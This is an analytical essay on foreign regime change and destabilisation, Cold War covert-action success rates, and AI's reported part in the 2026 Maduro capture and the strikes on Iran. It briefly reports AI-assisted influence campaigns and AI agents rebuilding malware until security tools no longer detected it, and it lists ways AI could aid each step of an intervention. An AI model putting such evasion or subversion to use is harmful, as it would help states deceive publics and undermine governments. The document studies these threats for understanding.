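# Could states use AI to topple or destabilise foreign governments, and what restrains them?

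## What counts as regime change or destabilisation, and where does AI come in?

In foreign policy, regime change means one state removing another country's leader or governing system. Destabilisation is deliberate foreign action that weakens a government's ability to rule, or its public support, whether or not the government falls. Both practices are old. Athens and Sparta backed factions and secretly paid orators to sway opinion, and in 1953 the American and British secret services overthrew Iran's elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. *A Measure Short of War* (Massari, 2026) takes both examples from an interview with the historian Jill Kastner. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because much of this work consists of reading, translating, writing, persuading and breaking into computers, and software can now do a good part of each.

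### Leaders, systems and coups

Scholars disagree about how much has to change before the term "regime change" applies. The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten require only that one government remove the "effective leader" of another state by force or coercion, and that the state stay formally sovereign afterwards, which excludes annexation. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, notes that they found 107 cases between 1816 and 2003, but objects that their definition leaves out failed attempts and interventions that reshaped a political system while its leader stayed in office, as Peceny thinks American pressure did in El Salvador in the 1980s. Lindsey O'Rourke, a scholar of American operations in the Cold War, uses a broader definition. A Mises Institute review quotes her as defining a regime as "either a state's leadership or its political processes and institutional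 arrangements". The broader definition is more useful, provided one always says whether the leadership or the political system has changed.

Destabilisation is harder to define. The most detailed official list is probably in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), which provides for sanctions on people who obstruct elections, try to overthrow a constitutional order, incite violent demonstrations, manipulate information, sabotage infrastructure or stir up armed conflict in a third country. The list covers only acts attributable to the Russian government, but the same acts by an American, Israeli or Chinese agency would also be destabilisation. A foreign service that pays a crowd to riot outside a parliament is destabilising the country even if the government survives.

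A coup d'état is a method of taking power suddenly and by force, usually used by people already inside the state. It counts as foreign regime change only if a foreign state plans, pays for or directs it. That can be hard to judge, as in Chile in 1973. The Belfer Center policy brief *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, by Downes and Monten, treats it as a US-backed coup, but "backed" can mean anything from drafting the plan to hinting that diplomatic recognition would follow. The important question is whether the plotters could have succeeded without foreign help, and outsiders can seldom be sure of the answer.

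### Hidden sponsors

Covert action is an operation meant to change conditions abroad while hiding the sponsoring state's role. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) explains that American law defines it in nearly the same words. A clandestine operation, such as a wiretap, conceals the activity itself, whereas a covert one can have public effects as long as nobody can prove who was behind it. The American arms flights to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s were covert until one of the planes came down with an American on board, exposing the US role. The US statute exempts intelligence gathering, ordinary diplomacy and "traditional military activities". The military exemption is wide, and troops under military command can act in complete secrecy without the operation legally counting as covert action. These exemptions determine which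 committee of Congress oversees an operation, so they are of little use for describing what other states do.

Kastner uses "subversion" for most of this and places it between diplomacy and war. War is organised violence by armies, and diplomacy is open negotiation and representation. Sanctions are open too, as the EU Council publishes its grounds for listing each person and gives that person a chance to reply. Public broadcasting, such as a state radio service that transmits abroad under its own name, is also open about its sponsor, but the Council still forbids operators in the EU to carry any content from the outlets it lists, whether or not they disguise who owns them. Kastner also warns against picturing these tools as a ladder on which a state leaves one rung to reach the next. A government can negotiate, impose sanctions and run agents against the same target in the same week, and only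 some of that is covert.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour in a target society, often under a false identity. A recent example centred on the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community, gave an address in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), people using ChatGPT, very likely from Russia, generated social media posts to promote the institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Most of the posts drew few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

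Cyber espionage is breaking into a computer system to copy information, such as a defence ministry's email. *Cyber Threats to Elections*, a lexicon from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, adds that the intruder neither alters the information nor affects anyone's access to it. A disruptive cyber operation damages, disables or manipulates the system, as when an intruder erases an election commission's disks on the night of the count. The US lexicon limits "disruption" to temporary effects, while the *Glossary* from EuRepoC, a European project that catalogues cyber incidents, includes permanent ones. The wider definition is more useful here, because a government that cannot pay its soldiers is in trouble whether or not it eventually recovers its data. Espionage and disruption both start with an intruder gaining control of a system. EuRepoC has a separate category for intruders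 who have done this and so far nothing more, and outsiders cannot tell which of the two they intend.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is responsible. EuRepoC divides it into technical attribution, which rests on forensic traces; political attribution, in which officials publicly name a culprit; and legal attribution, which assigns responsibility for a breach of law. A finding of one kind does not establish the others. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, traced a set of accounts to what was likely a team at a private Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments, which does not show that Beijing ordered the work. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI named no Russian agency and could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to several people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. Tracing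 an operation to Russia or any other country, or to a contractor that works for one, does not by itself show that the state was responsible.

### Three hard cases

A foreign government that openly funds an opposition party's campaign is, on a plain reading, engaged in destabilisation, because it is deliberately trying to reduce support for the incumbent. This is not covert action, since the sponsor is not hidden. Western governments may find this definition uncomfortable. Kastner recalls that after the Berlin Wall fell, non-governmental organisations began to do openly what the CIA had done in secret, such as training journalists and supporting civic groups, and that Moscow regarded this as subversion, especially after uprisings brought Western-leaning governments to power in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Training offered to every party is not destabilisation, even if the government objects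 to it, because its purpose is not to weaken the government. Calling something destabilisation also does not condemn it, and whether openly funding one party is unlawful depends on the legal meaning of coercion.

Leaking true documents before an election is also hard to classify, because people tend to equate influence operations with lies. EuRepoC calls this "hack-and-leak". Stealing the documents is a kind of cyber espionage that most states practise and tolerate. Publishing them makes it an influence operation, even if they are accurate, because the deception is about who is releasing them and why. Voters read a candidate's private messages without knowing that a foreign intelligence service chose which ones to release, and when. If the service published them under its own name, the act would be hostile but not covert, and if a disgruntled member of the candidate's staff leaked them unprompted,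 there would be no foreign operation.

A state can also seize a foreign head of state and leave the government in place. American forces did this to Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026, and the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as interim president. Latham (2026), in *Why whatever's happening in Venezuela isn't 'regime change'*, argues that the term means an attempt to transform how a country is governed. He contrasts Venezuela with Iraq in 2003, where the new order also shut out senior members of Saddam Hussein's party. CSIS's *From Regime Change to Regime Management* describes an interim president heavily dependent on the defence and interior ministers, "the men with the guns", who had served under Maduro. Under Downes and Monten's wider definition, the case clearly counts as regime change, though of the leader and not of the system. Hardly anyone contests the facts, and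 the dispute is over what the term means. The operation was not covert action, because Washington acknowledged it.

### The steps of an intervention

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) lists assassination, sponsored coups, election meddling and secret aid to dissidents as the usual covert methods. Each method involves roughly the same six steps, and AI could help with every step.

1. Learn about the target: who commands the palace guard, which ministers are in debt, what the public resents. AI can translate, sort and summarise intercepted or stolen material far faster than analysts can read it.
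2. Gain access to people, buildings or networks. Kastner's ancient example is the bribe that opens a city gate; AI can write the deceptive emails and intrusion software that open a computer network.
3. Shape opinion. Bismarck kept a secret fund for buying journalists and newspapers, and AI can produce posts, articles and invented personalities in many languages for very little money.
4. Find local allies, meaning officers, politicians or rebels who will take the risk. AI could pick out likely recruits from their writings and contacts, though somebody still has to win their trust.
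5. Remove or weaken the leadership. AI could help to track a leader's movements, or to disable communications at a chosen hour.
6. Sustain the successor. Carlos Castillo Armas, who came to power in Guatemala through a US-backed coup in 1954, was himself violently removed; AI could help a new government to watch its opponents and keep its offices running.

Few operations go through all six. A state that wants only to weaken a rival may stop at the third, and Kastner finds that great powers mostly limit themselves to information operations against one another because escalation would be too damaging. They have gone considerably further against much smaller states.

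### Cheaper operations and new outcomes

Most of the AI discussed here consists of large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, because its parameters, the numbers set by training, are public. This matters for restraint because OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the Burke Institute posts, but no developer can switch off a copy on an intelligence service's own computers. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. An agent asked to find a way into a network runs the scans, reads the results and tries the next step itself, whereas a chatbot gives advice.

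People who worry about AI and regime change usually make one of two claims, and often shift between them. The more modest claim is that AI reduces the labour needed for familiar operations, and there is direct evidence for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator, whom the company links to Russian state espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. A lone activist and several criminals also ran campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. People still chose the targets and reviewed the output. Anthropic found none of this activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so saving labour this way does not depend on having the best system available. However, Anthropic chose these cases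 as the most notable it had seen, so they are not a representative sample. They show how little labour an intrusion now takes, but not that any government was weaker afterwards.

The larger claim is that a big lead in AI would make new outcomes possible. For example, a state far ahead of its rivals might paralyse a well-defended government's communications and finances at the same time, or identify and recruit enough of its officials to bring it down without an invasion. No such case exists, so the claim is a forecast, and even many cheap influence campaigns would not confirm it.

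Kastner doubts that technology changes much in the long run, because whatever helps the subverter also helps the defender. This is a serious objection to the modest claim, since the balance may hardly change if subversion and defence both become easier. It has less force against the larger claim, which supposes that one side has tools the other lacks. That claim depends on how wide such a lead could become, how long it would last, and whether governments fall because they lack things AI can supply.

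## How often have past attempts to change foreign governments worked?

Whether AI could help bring down governments depends partly on why past foreign attempts succeeded or failed. Political scientists have compiled several long lists of these attempts. Each scholar uses a different test of success, so the success rate from one list is a poor guide to the cases on another.

### American attempts in the Cold War

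The fullest record of covert attempts comes from O'Rourke, who lists 64 covert and six overt American efforts between 1947 and 1989 and required three primary documents for each case. O'Rourke counts an attempt as a success if the side Washington backed took power during the operation. Of the covert attempts, 25 (39 per cent) succeeded, as did four of the six overt ones, though six cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Individual plots probably failed more often than campaigns did, because each case is a campaign against a country and can include several plots. For example, the three coups that the United States encouraged in quick succession in Guatemala in 1954 count as one case.

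Results varied enormously with the method:

| Covert method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Secret funding and propaganda in elections | 16 | 12 |
| Military coups | 13 | 9 |
| Support for democratic movements in authoritarian states | 8 | 4 |
| Support for armed dissidents | 35 | 4 |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 |

The rows add up to more than 64 because many campaigns combined methods. The election results overstate what American help achieved, since the parties Washington backed in France, Italy and Japan already led in the polls. In those countries Washington was also trying to keep a governing party in office, which is the opposite of removing a government. O'Rourke includes such cases, reasoning that every free election is a scheduled opportunity to change the government. Without these four cases (one in France, one in Japan and two in Italy), the covert success rate falls to 21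 out of 60, or 35 per cent.

Success also depended on the target. Covert attempts succeeded about 70 per cent of the time against American allies, 43 per cent against non-aligned states and 10 per cent against Soviet allies. O'Rourke explains this as a trade-off between an operation's size and its secrecy. Only a strong opposition can overthrow a strong government, and a foreign state can hardly build one up without revealing itself. In a friendly democracy, American agents could travel freely and meet politicians without attracting notice, and a small operation was sometimes enough. Covert action therefore worked best against the states that threatened the United States least. Reviewing O'Rourke's book in *Roundtable 13-3*, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) find it puzzling that supposedly calculating leaders persisted with a method that usually failed. Rovner suggests that leaders may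 knowingly attempt operations that are unlikely to succeed if they expect to escape the blame.

### Foreign help in elections

In *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin counts 117 election interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They took place in about one in nine of the competitive national elections for executive office in those years. Levin counts a case only if the foreign power deliberately acted for or against one side, at some actual or potential loss to itself. Paying for a party's campaign counts, as does publicly threatening to cut off aid, but praising a candidate does not. In *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (2025), Levin extended the count to 2014 and searched the earlier years again for missed cases. The list grew by 37 per cent, and Levin found no shift in the effect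 of interventions since the Cold War. Both versions end before Russia's activity in the 2016 American election.

Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* estimates how far foreign help moved the vote, rather than whether the favoured side won, after allowing for economic growth, the previous result and other circumstances. The favoured side gained about three percentage points on average, which can decide a close race but not a lopsided one. Open interventions added about 5.4 points and covert ones about 2.3, and in Levin's main model the covert effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative. A plausible explanation for it is that a great power can publicly promise or withdraw resources on a scale that no local politician can match, while covert help has to stay small. Propaganda under a false name, which AI makes cheaper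 to produce, is a form of covert help.

The estimate for Soviet and Russian interventions alone is similar, at 3.3 points, but it rests on as few as 22 usable cases and could be due to chance. According to Levin's model, Soviet help played an important part in the narrow victory of Willy Brandt's Social Democrats in West Germany in 1972, when they won 230 seats to their main rivals' 225. A covert Soviet effort in India's 1977 election failed.

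### After the government falls

*Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) examines what happened after foreign states removed governments over the past two centuries. Akarinohon's *Regime change*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives the total as 120 leaders removed between 1816 and 2011. The list includes only completed removals, so it cannot show how often attempts succeeded. Downes judges success by the consequences, which were mostly bad. Regime change made civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and it did not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely.

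Downes gives two reasons. Overthrowing a government sometimes causes its army to disintegrate, which sends thousands of armed men into the countryside to fight the intervener. The new leader also has to satisfy both a foreign patron and a domestic public, who usually want different things.

O'Rourke's figures also show no measurable improvement in relations with the United States after successful covert attempts, and far more conflict after failed ones. In any ten years of the Cold War, about 5 per cent of countries that Washington had left alone had a militarised dispute with it, meaning a threat, display or use of force short of war. The figure was 5.6 per cent where a covert attempt had succeeded and 50 per cent where one had failed.

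O'Rourke and Downes disagree about which attempts lead to civil war. About 40 per cent of the countries that the United States targeted covertly had a civil war within ten years, compared with 20 per cent of the others. When O'Rourke compared the targeted countries with similar ones, only failed attempts remained clearly linked to civil war, whereas Downes finds a higher risk after completed removals. The most likely reason for the difference is that Downes includes invasions, which can destroy an army, while a successful coup usually leaves the army in charge.

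The evidence on democracy and living standards is also mixed. Absher, Grier and Grier (2023) studied five Latin American countries after CIA-sponsored regime changes and found moderate declines in income per head and large declines in democracy scores, the rule of law, freedom of speech and civil liberties. Five countries in one region are a narrow basis for a general rule, however. O'Rourke studied all the covert attempts and found no consistent effect on democracy after matching. The two results are compatible because her sample includes failed operations and operations meant to replace a dictatorship with a democracy.

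### Why the estimates are uncertain

Governments do not choose their targets at random. If they mostly back people who were going to win anyway, the success rate will make intervention look more effective than it is. The same list of cases can also overstate the harm if governments mostly intervene in countries that are already unstable, because some of the later wars and coups would have happened without the intervention.

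O'Rourke and Levin try to correct for this by matching, which means comparing each case with similar countries or elections where no great power intervened. In studying civil war, O'Rourke matched countries on wealth, population, terrain, earlier wars and several other traits. But matching can only account for what scholars have recorded, so it would miss a private report that the palace guard was wavering, even if that report was why a president approved the operation.

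Levin doubts that great powers mainly help likely winners, because a candidate who expects to win has good reason to refuse help that would leave them indebted to a foreign power. Boris Yeltsin, for example, had only 8 per cent in the polls before a very large American intervention helped him win re-election as Russia's president in 1996. But the cases of France, Italy and Japan suggest that great powers do mainly help likely winners. Levin's matching does not settle the question, because it relies on indirect measures of a candidate's chances, such as economic growth.

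For Latin America, Absher and colleagues partly answer the worry about instability. Their research summary, *The Consequences of CIA-Sponsored Regime Change in Latin America*, reports that the CIA's targets were, if anything, richer and more democratic than other countries in the region that had coups. The targets' later decline is therefore hard to attribute to worse starting conditions.

Lists of past attempts would also miss any covert operation that succeeded and stayed secret. O'Rourke replies that the CIA's internal histories, including a file of potentially incriminating acts compiled on its director's orders during the Watergate scandal, contain no previously unknown successes. That is fairly reassuring about the United States, but comparable records do not exist for most other governments. Levin could cover Soviet operations only because a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled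 out summaries of the agency's files.

### Guatemala in 1954 and Cuba in 1961

President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the operation against Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, in August 1953. Árbenz had expropriated land from the American-owned United Fruit Company and worked with local communists. The CIA chose an exiled colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, and armed and trained a few hundred men for him in neighbouring countries. On 1 May 1954 a radio station called the Voice of Liberation began broadcasting, supposedly from a rebel camp in the Guatemalan jungle, but its announcers recorded the programmes in Florida and the transmitter was in Nicaragua. Later that month a shipload of Czechoslovak weapons reached Árbenz, and the United States responded openly by arming Honduras and Nicaragua and sending its navy to patrol the coast.

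Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras on 18 June with fewer than 500 men and did badly. A garrison of about thirty soldiers stopped one column at Gualán, and police and dock workers drove off another at Puerto Barrios. The radio station, however, falsely reported that large rebel columns were closing in on the capital, while a few CIA aircraft dropped leaflets and bombs there. After a government pilot defected, the station broadcast his appeal to his former colleagues. Árbenz, no longer sure of his pilots, grounded the air force.

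The army could have defeated the invaders, but its officers at the front refused to fight. They feared Castillo Armas less than the American troops they expected to follow if he lost. The high command would not arm civilians either, and Árbenz resigned on 27 June. The deception worked because it exaggerated a threat the officers already had reason to believe in. The same broadcasts from a distant country with no navy offshore would probably have achieved little. Castillo Armas took power within a few weeks, but an assassin killed him in 1957, and a 36-year civil war began in 1960.

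Several of the same CIA officers then planned the invasion of Cuba. On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, hoping that Fidel Castro's government would collapse as Árbenz's had. But Castro had replaced the old army with a loyal one, so there were few wavering officers to frighten, and the Cuban police arrested many thousands of suspected opponents once the attack began. The operation had grown too large to hide, and American newspapers had reported on the exiles' training camps months earlier. Concern for secrecy still kept the force too small to win. President John F. Kennedy cancelled a second round of air strikes to keep the American role deniable, and Castro's surviving aircraft sank the exiles' supply ships. The invasion was over within three days. According to a review from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, the failure also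 drew Cuba closer to the Soviet Union and helped bring on the missile crisis of 1962.

### Iran and Chile

The 1953 coup in Iran nearly failed. On the night of 15 August, Prime Minister Mosaddegh's guards arrested the officer who brought the shah's order dismissing him. The shah fled the country, and CIA headquarters was ready to give up. Four days later crowds, some of them paid, joined army units in the streets of Tehran, and Mosaddegh fell. Historians still argue over how much American and British agents contributed that day and how much was done by Iranian officers, clerics and politicians acting for their own reasons. The shah ruled until the revolution of 1979, which brought a far more hostile government to power.

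In Chile, the United States paid more than half the campaign costs of Eduardo Frei, who won the presidency in 1964, but it could not stop the socialist Salvador Allende from coming first in the 1970 election. The CIA then encouraged officers to stage a coup before Congress could confirm him. Plotters shot the army's commander, René Schneider, while trying to kidnap him, and his death rallied support for the constitution. Washington then restricted Chile's credit and funded the opposition until the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. US Senate investigators later found no hard evidence of direct American help with the 1973 coup. O'Rourke records the American efforts from 1962 to 1973 as a single success, which hides the failure of 1970 and leaves open how much Washington contributed to the outcome.

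### Soviet and Russian interventions

Moscow relied more on its army, which often worked close to its own borders. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 and installed János Kádár, who stayed in power for more than thirty years. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 met almost no armed resistance, but the politicians whom Moscow expected to form a new government could not do so because of public hostility. The Soviet leadership had to leave the reformer Alexander Dubček in office until the following April.

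In Afghanistan, Soviet special forces killed President Hafizullah Amin in his palace in December 1979, and Moscow replaced him with Babrak Karmal. Soviet troops took the capital quickly but then fought for nine years without defeating the rebels, and Moscow forced Karmal out in 1986. Political pressure without an invasion could fail completely, as it did when Stalin tried to remove Josip Broz Tito in Yugoslavia after 1948.

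In February 2022 Russian columns advanced on Kyiv, apparently expecting the Ukrainian government to collapse within days. A note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) on Downes's book treats this failure to remove the government as unusual. In Afghanistan after 2001, in Iraq and in Libya, the United States and its allies removed governments easily but struggled to replace them.

### Why attempts failed

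Most covert attempts were exposed. In more than 70 per cent of O'Rourke's covert cases, people in the target country accused the United States at the time, so a government that survived usually knew whom to blame. Exposure warned the target and restricted what the sponsor could do next, as in Cuba, but it did not always stop the operation. American aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua continued for years after it became public, and the dispute went to the International Court of Justice.

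Security forces also infiltrated secret networks. One CIA officer who worked against the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam estimated a 50 per cent chance that a resistance cell of just ten people had been infiltrated. Hundreds of men died in early operations behind the Iron Curtain, most of which began before planners understood how thoroughly the police had destroyed any opposition. By 1952 State Department planners described the police methods there as approaching "'1984' efficiency". Poor knowledge of the target also undermined the Bay of Pigs invasion and Russia's advance on Kyiv, whose planners mistook discontent, or their own hopes, for readiness to rise up or surrender.

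Local allies had aims of their own. A Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated American assassination plots in the 1970s, criticised officials for believing they could control the dissidents they supported. In South Vietnam in 1963, the United States encouraged generals to overthrow President Ngo Dinh Diem, and they killed him without explicit American approval. The coup was supposed to stabilise the country so that the United States could leave, but it drew American forces deeper into the war.

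The successor government was often the hardest part. Roughly half of the governments that came to power through American covert action later fell to assassination, coup, revolution or war. O'Rourke argues that the pressures that had led the old government to defy Washington usually acted on the new one too. Leaders who gave in to those pressures disappointed Washington, while those who resisted them looked like puppets at home. O'Rourke finds that the only installed leaders who kept serving American interests for long were those who could not survive without American aid.

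## What part did AI play in the capture of Maduro and the war on Iran?

In early 2026 the United States openly used force against two foreign governments, seizing President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January and joining Israel in a war on Iran on 28 February. The American military already had large language models on its classified systems, and some headlines have given AI much of the credit for what followed. A Pentagon official has described under oath what AI did in Iran. The evidence on Venezuela is weaker, consisting of press reports and statements in which officials mostly praise other things.

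### The raid on Caracas

The Pentagon called the operation Absolute Resolve. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that day that more than 150 aircraft had taken part and that intelligence officers had spent months learning where Maduro lived and how he moved. Helicopters brought special forces to his compound shortly after two in the morning. The troops took Maduro and his wife to New York, where he pleaded not guilty. Cuba, which had supplied some of his guards, said 32 of its personnel died.

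In a Fox News interview that morning, President Donald Trump stressed that the troops had rehearsed "like nobody's ever seen" and that the United States had turned off "almost all of the lights in Caracas", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Calls in for a Live Interview on Fox and Friends* (2026). He also said that the defenders "pressed buttons and nothing worked". Fortune (2026) noted that he did not explain how American forces had cut the power. Jamming, a disruptive cyber operation or bombs on power lines could each account for some of these failures, and none of them requires AI.

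The most specific official account came eight months later from Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director. *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) quotes him telling a conference that the raid depended on a "flawless intelligence picture" built on cyber operations. He said that without it the agency could not have helped special forces locate Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing. Ellis was describing cyber espionage, and he did not say which systems the CIA had entered.

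At the same event, Ellis also said that AI brings "speed and scale that would be unimaginable without these AI tools" to cyber operations, but he was describing the agency's work in general and did not connect AI to the raid. His two statements together do not show that AI found Maduro. CIA operators may well have used AI to sort what they stole, but this is an inference from Ellis's boast earlier in the year about an intelligence report generated entirely by AI. Ellis also had reasons to speak generously about cyber operations and AI, because the CIA had promoted its cyber division to a full mission center only late in 2025 and he was arguing that officers should get AI tools quickly.

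### Was Claude involved?

The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during the operation, according to AFP's *US judges grill Pentagon over blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Journal said the Pentagon had access to Claude through Palantir, whose data platforms many American agencies use. Judging by later coverage, neither report establishes what Claude did.

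Claude's general military use is much better documented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes three federal appeals judges, who wrote in April that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The tasks described in the court papers include processing classified documents, summarising threat assessments and translating intercepted messages. Anthropic has publicly acknowledged that national-security customers also use Claude for simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Any of this could have helped prepare the raid. But a report that the military used Claude "during" an operation would be true even if an analyst had only used it to shorten a memo on Venezuelan radar.

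On 25 September, the same court ruled in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Some outlets then reported that the judges had confirmed Claude's role in capturing Maduro. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) was one such report, but its text supports less than its headline. According to Martinez, the court wrote that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns early in 2026 about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation", which it did not name. Anthropic had submitted press reports about the Maduro raid to the court, and the judges mentioned the company's suggestion that the incident took place during a "kinetic operation" (one involving physical force) to capture a foreign head of state.

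The judges repeated one party's suggestion without finding it to be true. They did not need to settle the point to decide whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and they ruled that it could. Still, it is hard to think of another operation in early 2026 that fits the description, and Claude probably had some part in the Venezuelan operation. How important that part was is unknown. Martinez, a journalist, suggests that Claude may have tracked people or vehicles, but this is a guess based on what such a system could do.

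### Trump's questions to Grok

Trump himself may have consulted a different chatbot about capturing Maduro. TIME (2026) interviewed him at the White House on 28 September and published a profile three days later. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) summarises what the profile says about Venezuela. According to an unnamed official who was present, Trump spent hours in the Oval Office with Elon Musk in December 2025, asking questions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, including how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Celebrations followed the raid, and other officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

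Only one anonymous witness supports the account of the exchange, and TIME's report included no response to it from the White House, Musk or xAI. There may be better evidence in Trump's AI conversations. Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have asked the White House to preserve these conversations, which they say may qualify as official records.

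Even if the account is accurate, it does not show that Grok caused the raid. TechCrunch summarised the exchange by saying that Grok encouraged Trump to capture Maduro, but TIME describes a forecast of public opinion. A president who already wanted to act could easily take such a forecast as encouragement. But by December, American forces were already attacking Venezuelan boats, and the CIA had been watching Maduro for months.

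The forecast was also the easy part, since Maduro's unpopularity was common knowledge and a chatbot trained on public text could be expected to repeat it. In most of the past cases, the difficult questions were whether the security forces would stay united and who would govern afterwards. Nothing in the reported exchange covers either question.

### Maven and the first days of the war on Iran

Project Maven is the US military's AI-assisted targeting programme. Its main software, the Maven Smart System, gathers satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a shared map. Image-recognition programs mark objects that might be targets, such as a missile launcher under a bridge. Officers decide which ones to attack, and the software helps them match each target with an available aircraft or missile. The system also includes a language model, which mainly summarises reports, answers questions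 about them and drafts plans.

SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes a June 2026 sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He said that Maven had enabled American forces to attack 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports a higher rate at the start of the war, saying that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

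If the two figures count targets the same way and cover the same days, about half the targets in the four-day total were struck on the first day. That would make sense if planners had prepared much of the first day's list in advance. Air bases and command bunkers do not move, and American and Israeli intelligence had studied Iran's for years. AI probably helped more in the following days, when staff had to find mobile launchers, check what the first bombs had destroyed and assign new targets quickly.

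Stanley had a reason to emphasise the technology, because his statement supported the government in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre. The Justice Department was arguing that shutting off the power would harm national security. It is also unclear which AI he was crediting. SpaceWar's report says Maven enabled the 2,000 strikes, whereas Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, attributes them to Grok itself.

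The dates favour the first reading. Maven's first language model was Claude. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, the day before the war began, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, as Fox News (2026) reported. In March the government acknowledged that the military was still using Claude in the war. Grok may have contributed later, or alongside Claude, but it was probably not the main reason for the pace of the first four days. Fields also quotes a list of Grok's military uses, most of which are staff work done well before anyone fires. The list includes report writing, supply forecasts, personnel management and analysis of enemy positions.

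### The school in Minab

One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Nobody has publicly shown what AI contributed to the error. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

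These statements could all be true. Suppose an old database still listed the building as part of a military site. Maven could have displayed the entry as designed, and an officer with hundreds of other targets to review could have approved it without asking for a recent photograph. The software would then have worked correctly, a human would have made the final decision, and officials could still fairly call the result over-reliance on AI. Alternatively, analysts may have put the building on a target list years ago, with AI playing no part. Records of who approved the target and what they saw on the screen would distinguish between these explanations.

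The strike also matters for the war's political aims, because a foreign power that hopes people will rise against their government has good reason not to kill their children. If faster targeting left less time for checks, it undermined those aims.

### Who governs now?

On the first day of the war, Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the attack would create the conditions for them to take their fate into their own hands. Both leaders left the overthrow to the Iranian public and did not promise to install a new government.

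Strikes that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within about ten days, the clerical assembly that appoints the supreme leader chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. By mid-June the Islamic Republic was under an American blockade and preparing for two months of peace talks with Washington.

AlterNet's *'Jimmy Carter disaster'* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed opposition leader María Corina Machado's ability to lead Venezuela and said of the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, and her colleagues, "They're giving us everything that we feel is necessary". Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Reporters from the New York Times* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which an interviewer from the newspaper put it to Trump that he had declared the United States in charge for the foreseeable future. In October TIME wrote that Maduro's removal and Rodríguez's rise had brought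 Venezuela "into Washington's orbit".

The capture of Maduro and the killing of Khamenei both count as regime change of the leader but not of the system. Washington gained a more cooperative government in Caracas, but in Tehran it faced a government led by Khamenei's son. Iran was a failure by O'Rourke's test, which is whether the side Washington backed took power. Venezuela is harder to score because Washington passed over the opposition and reached an agreement with people who had served Maduro.

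### What would have happened without AI?

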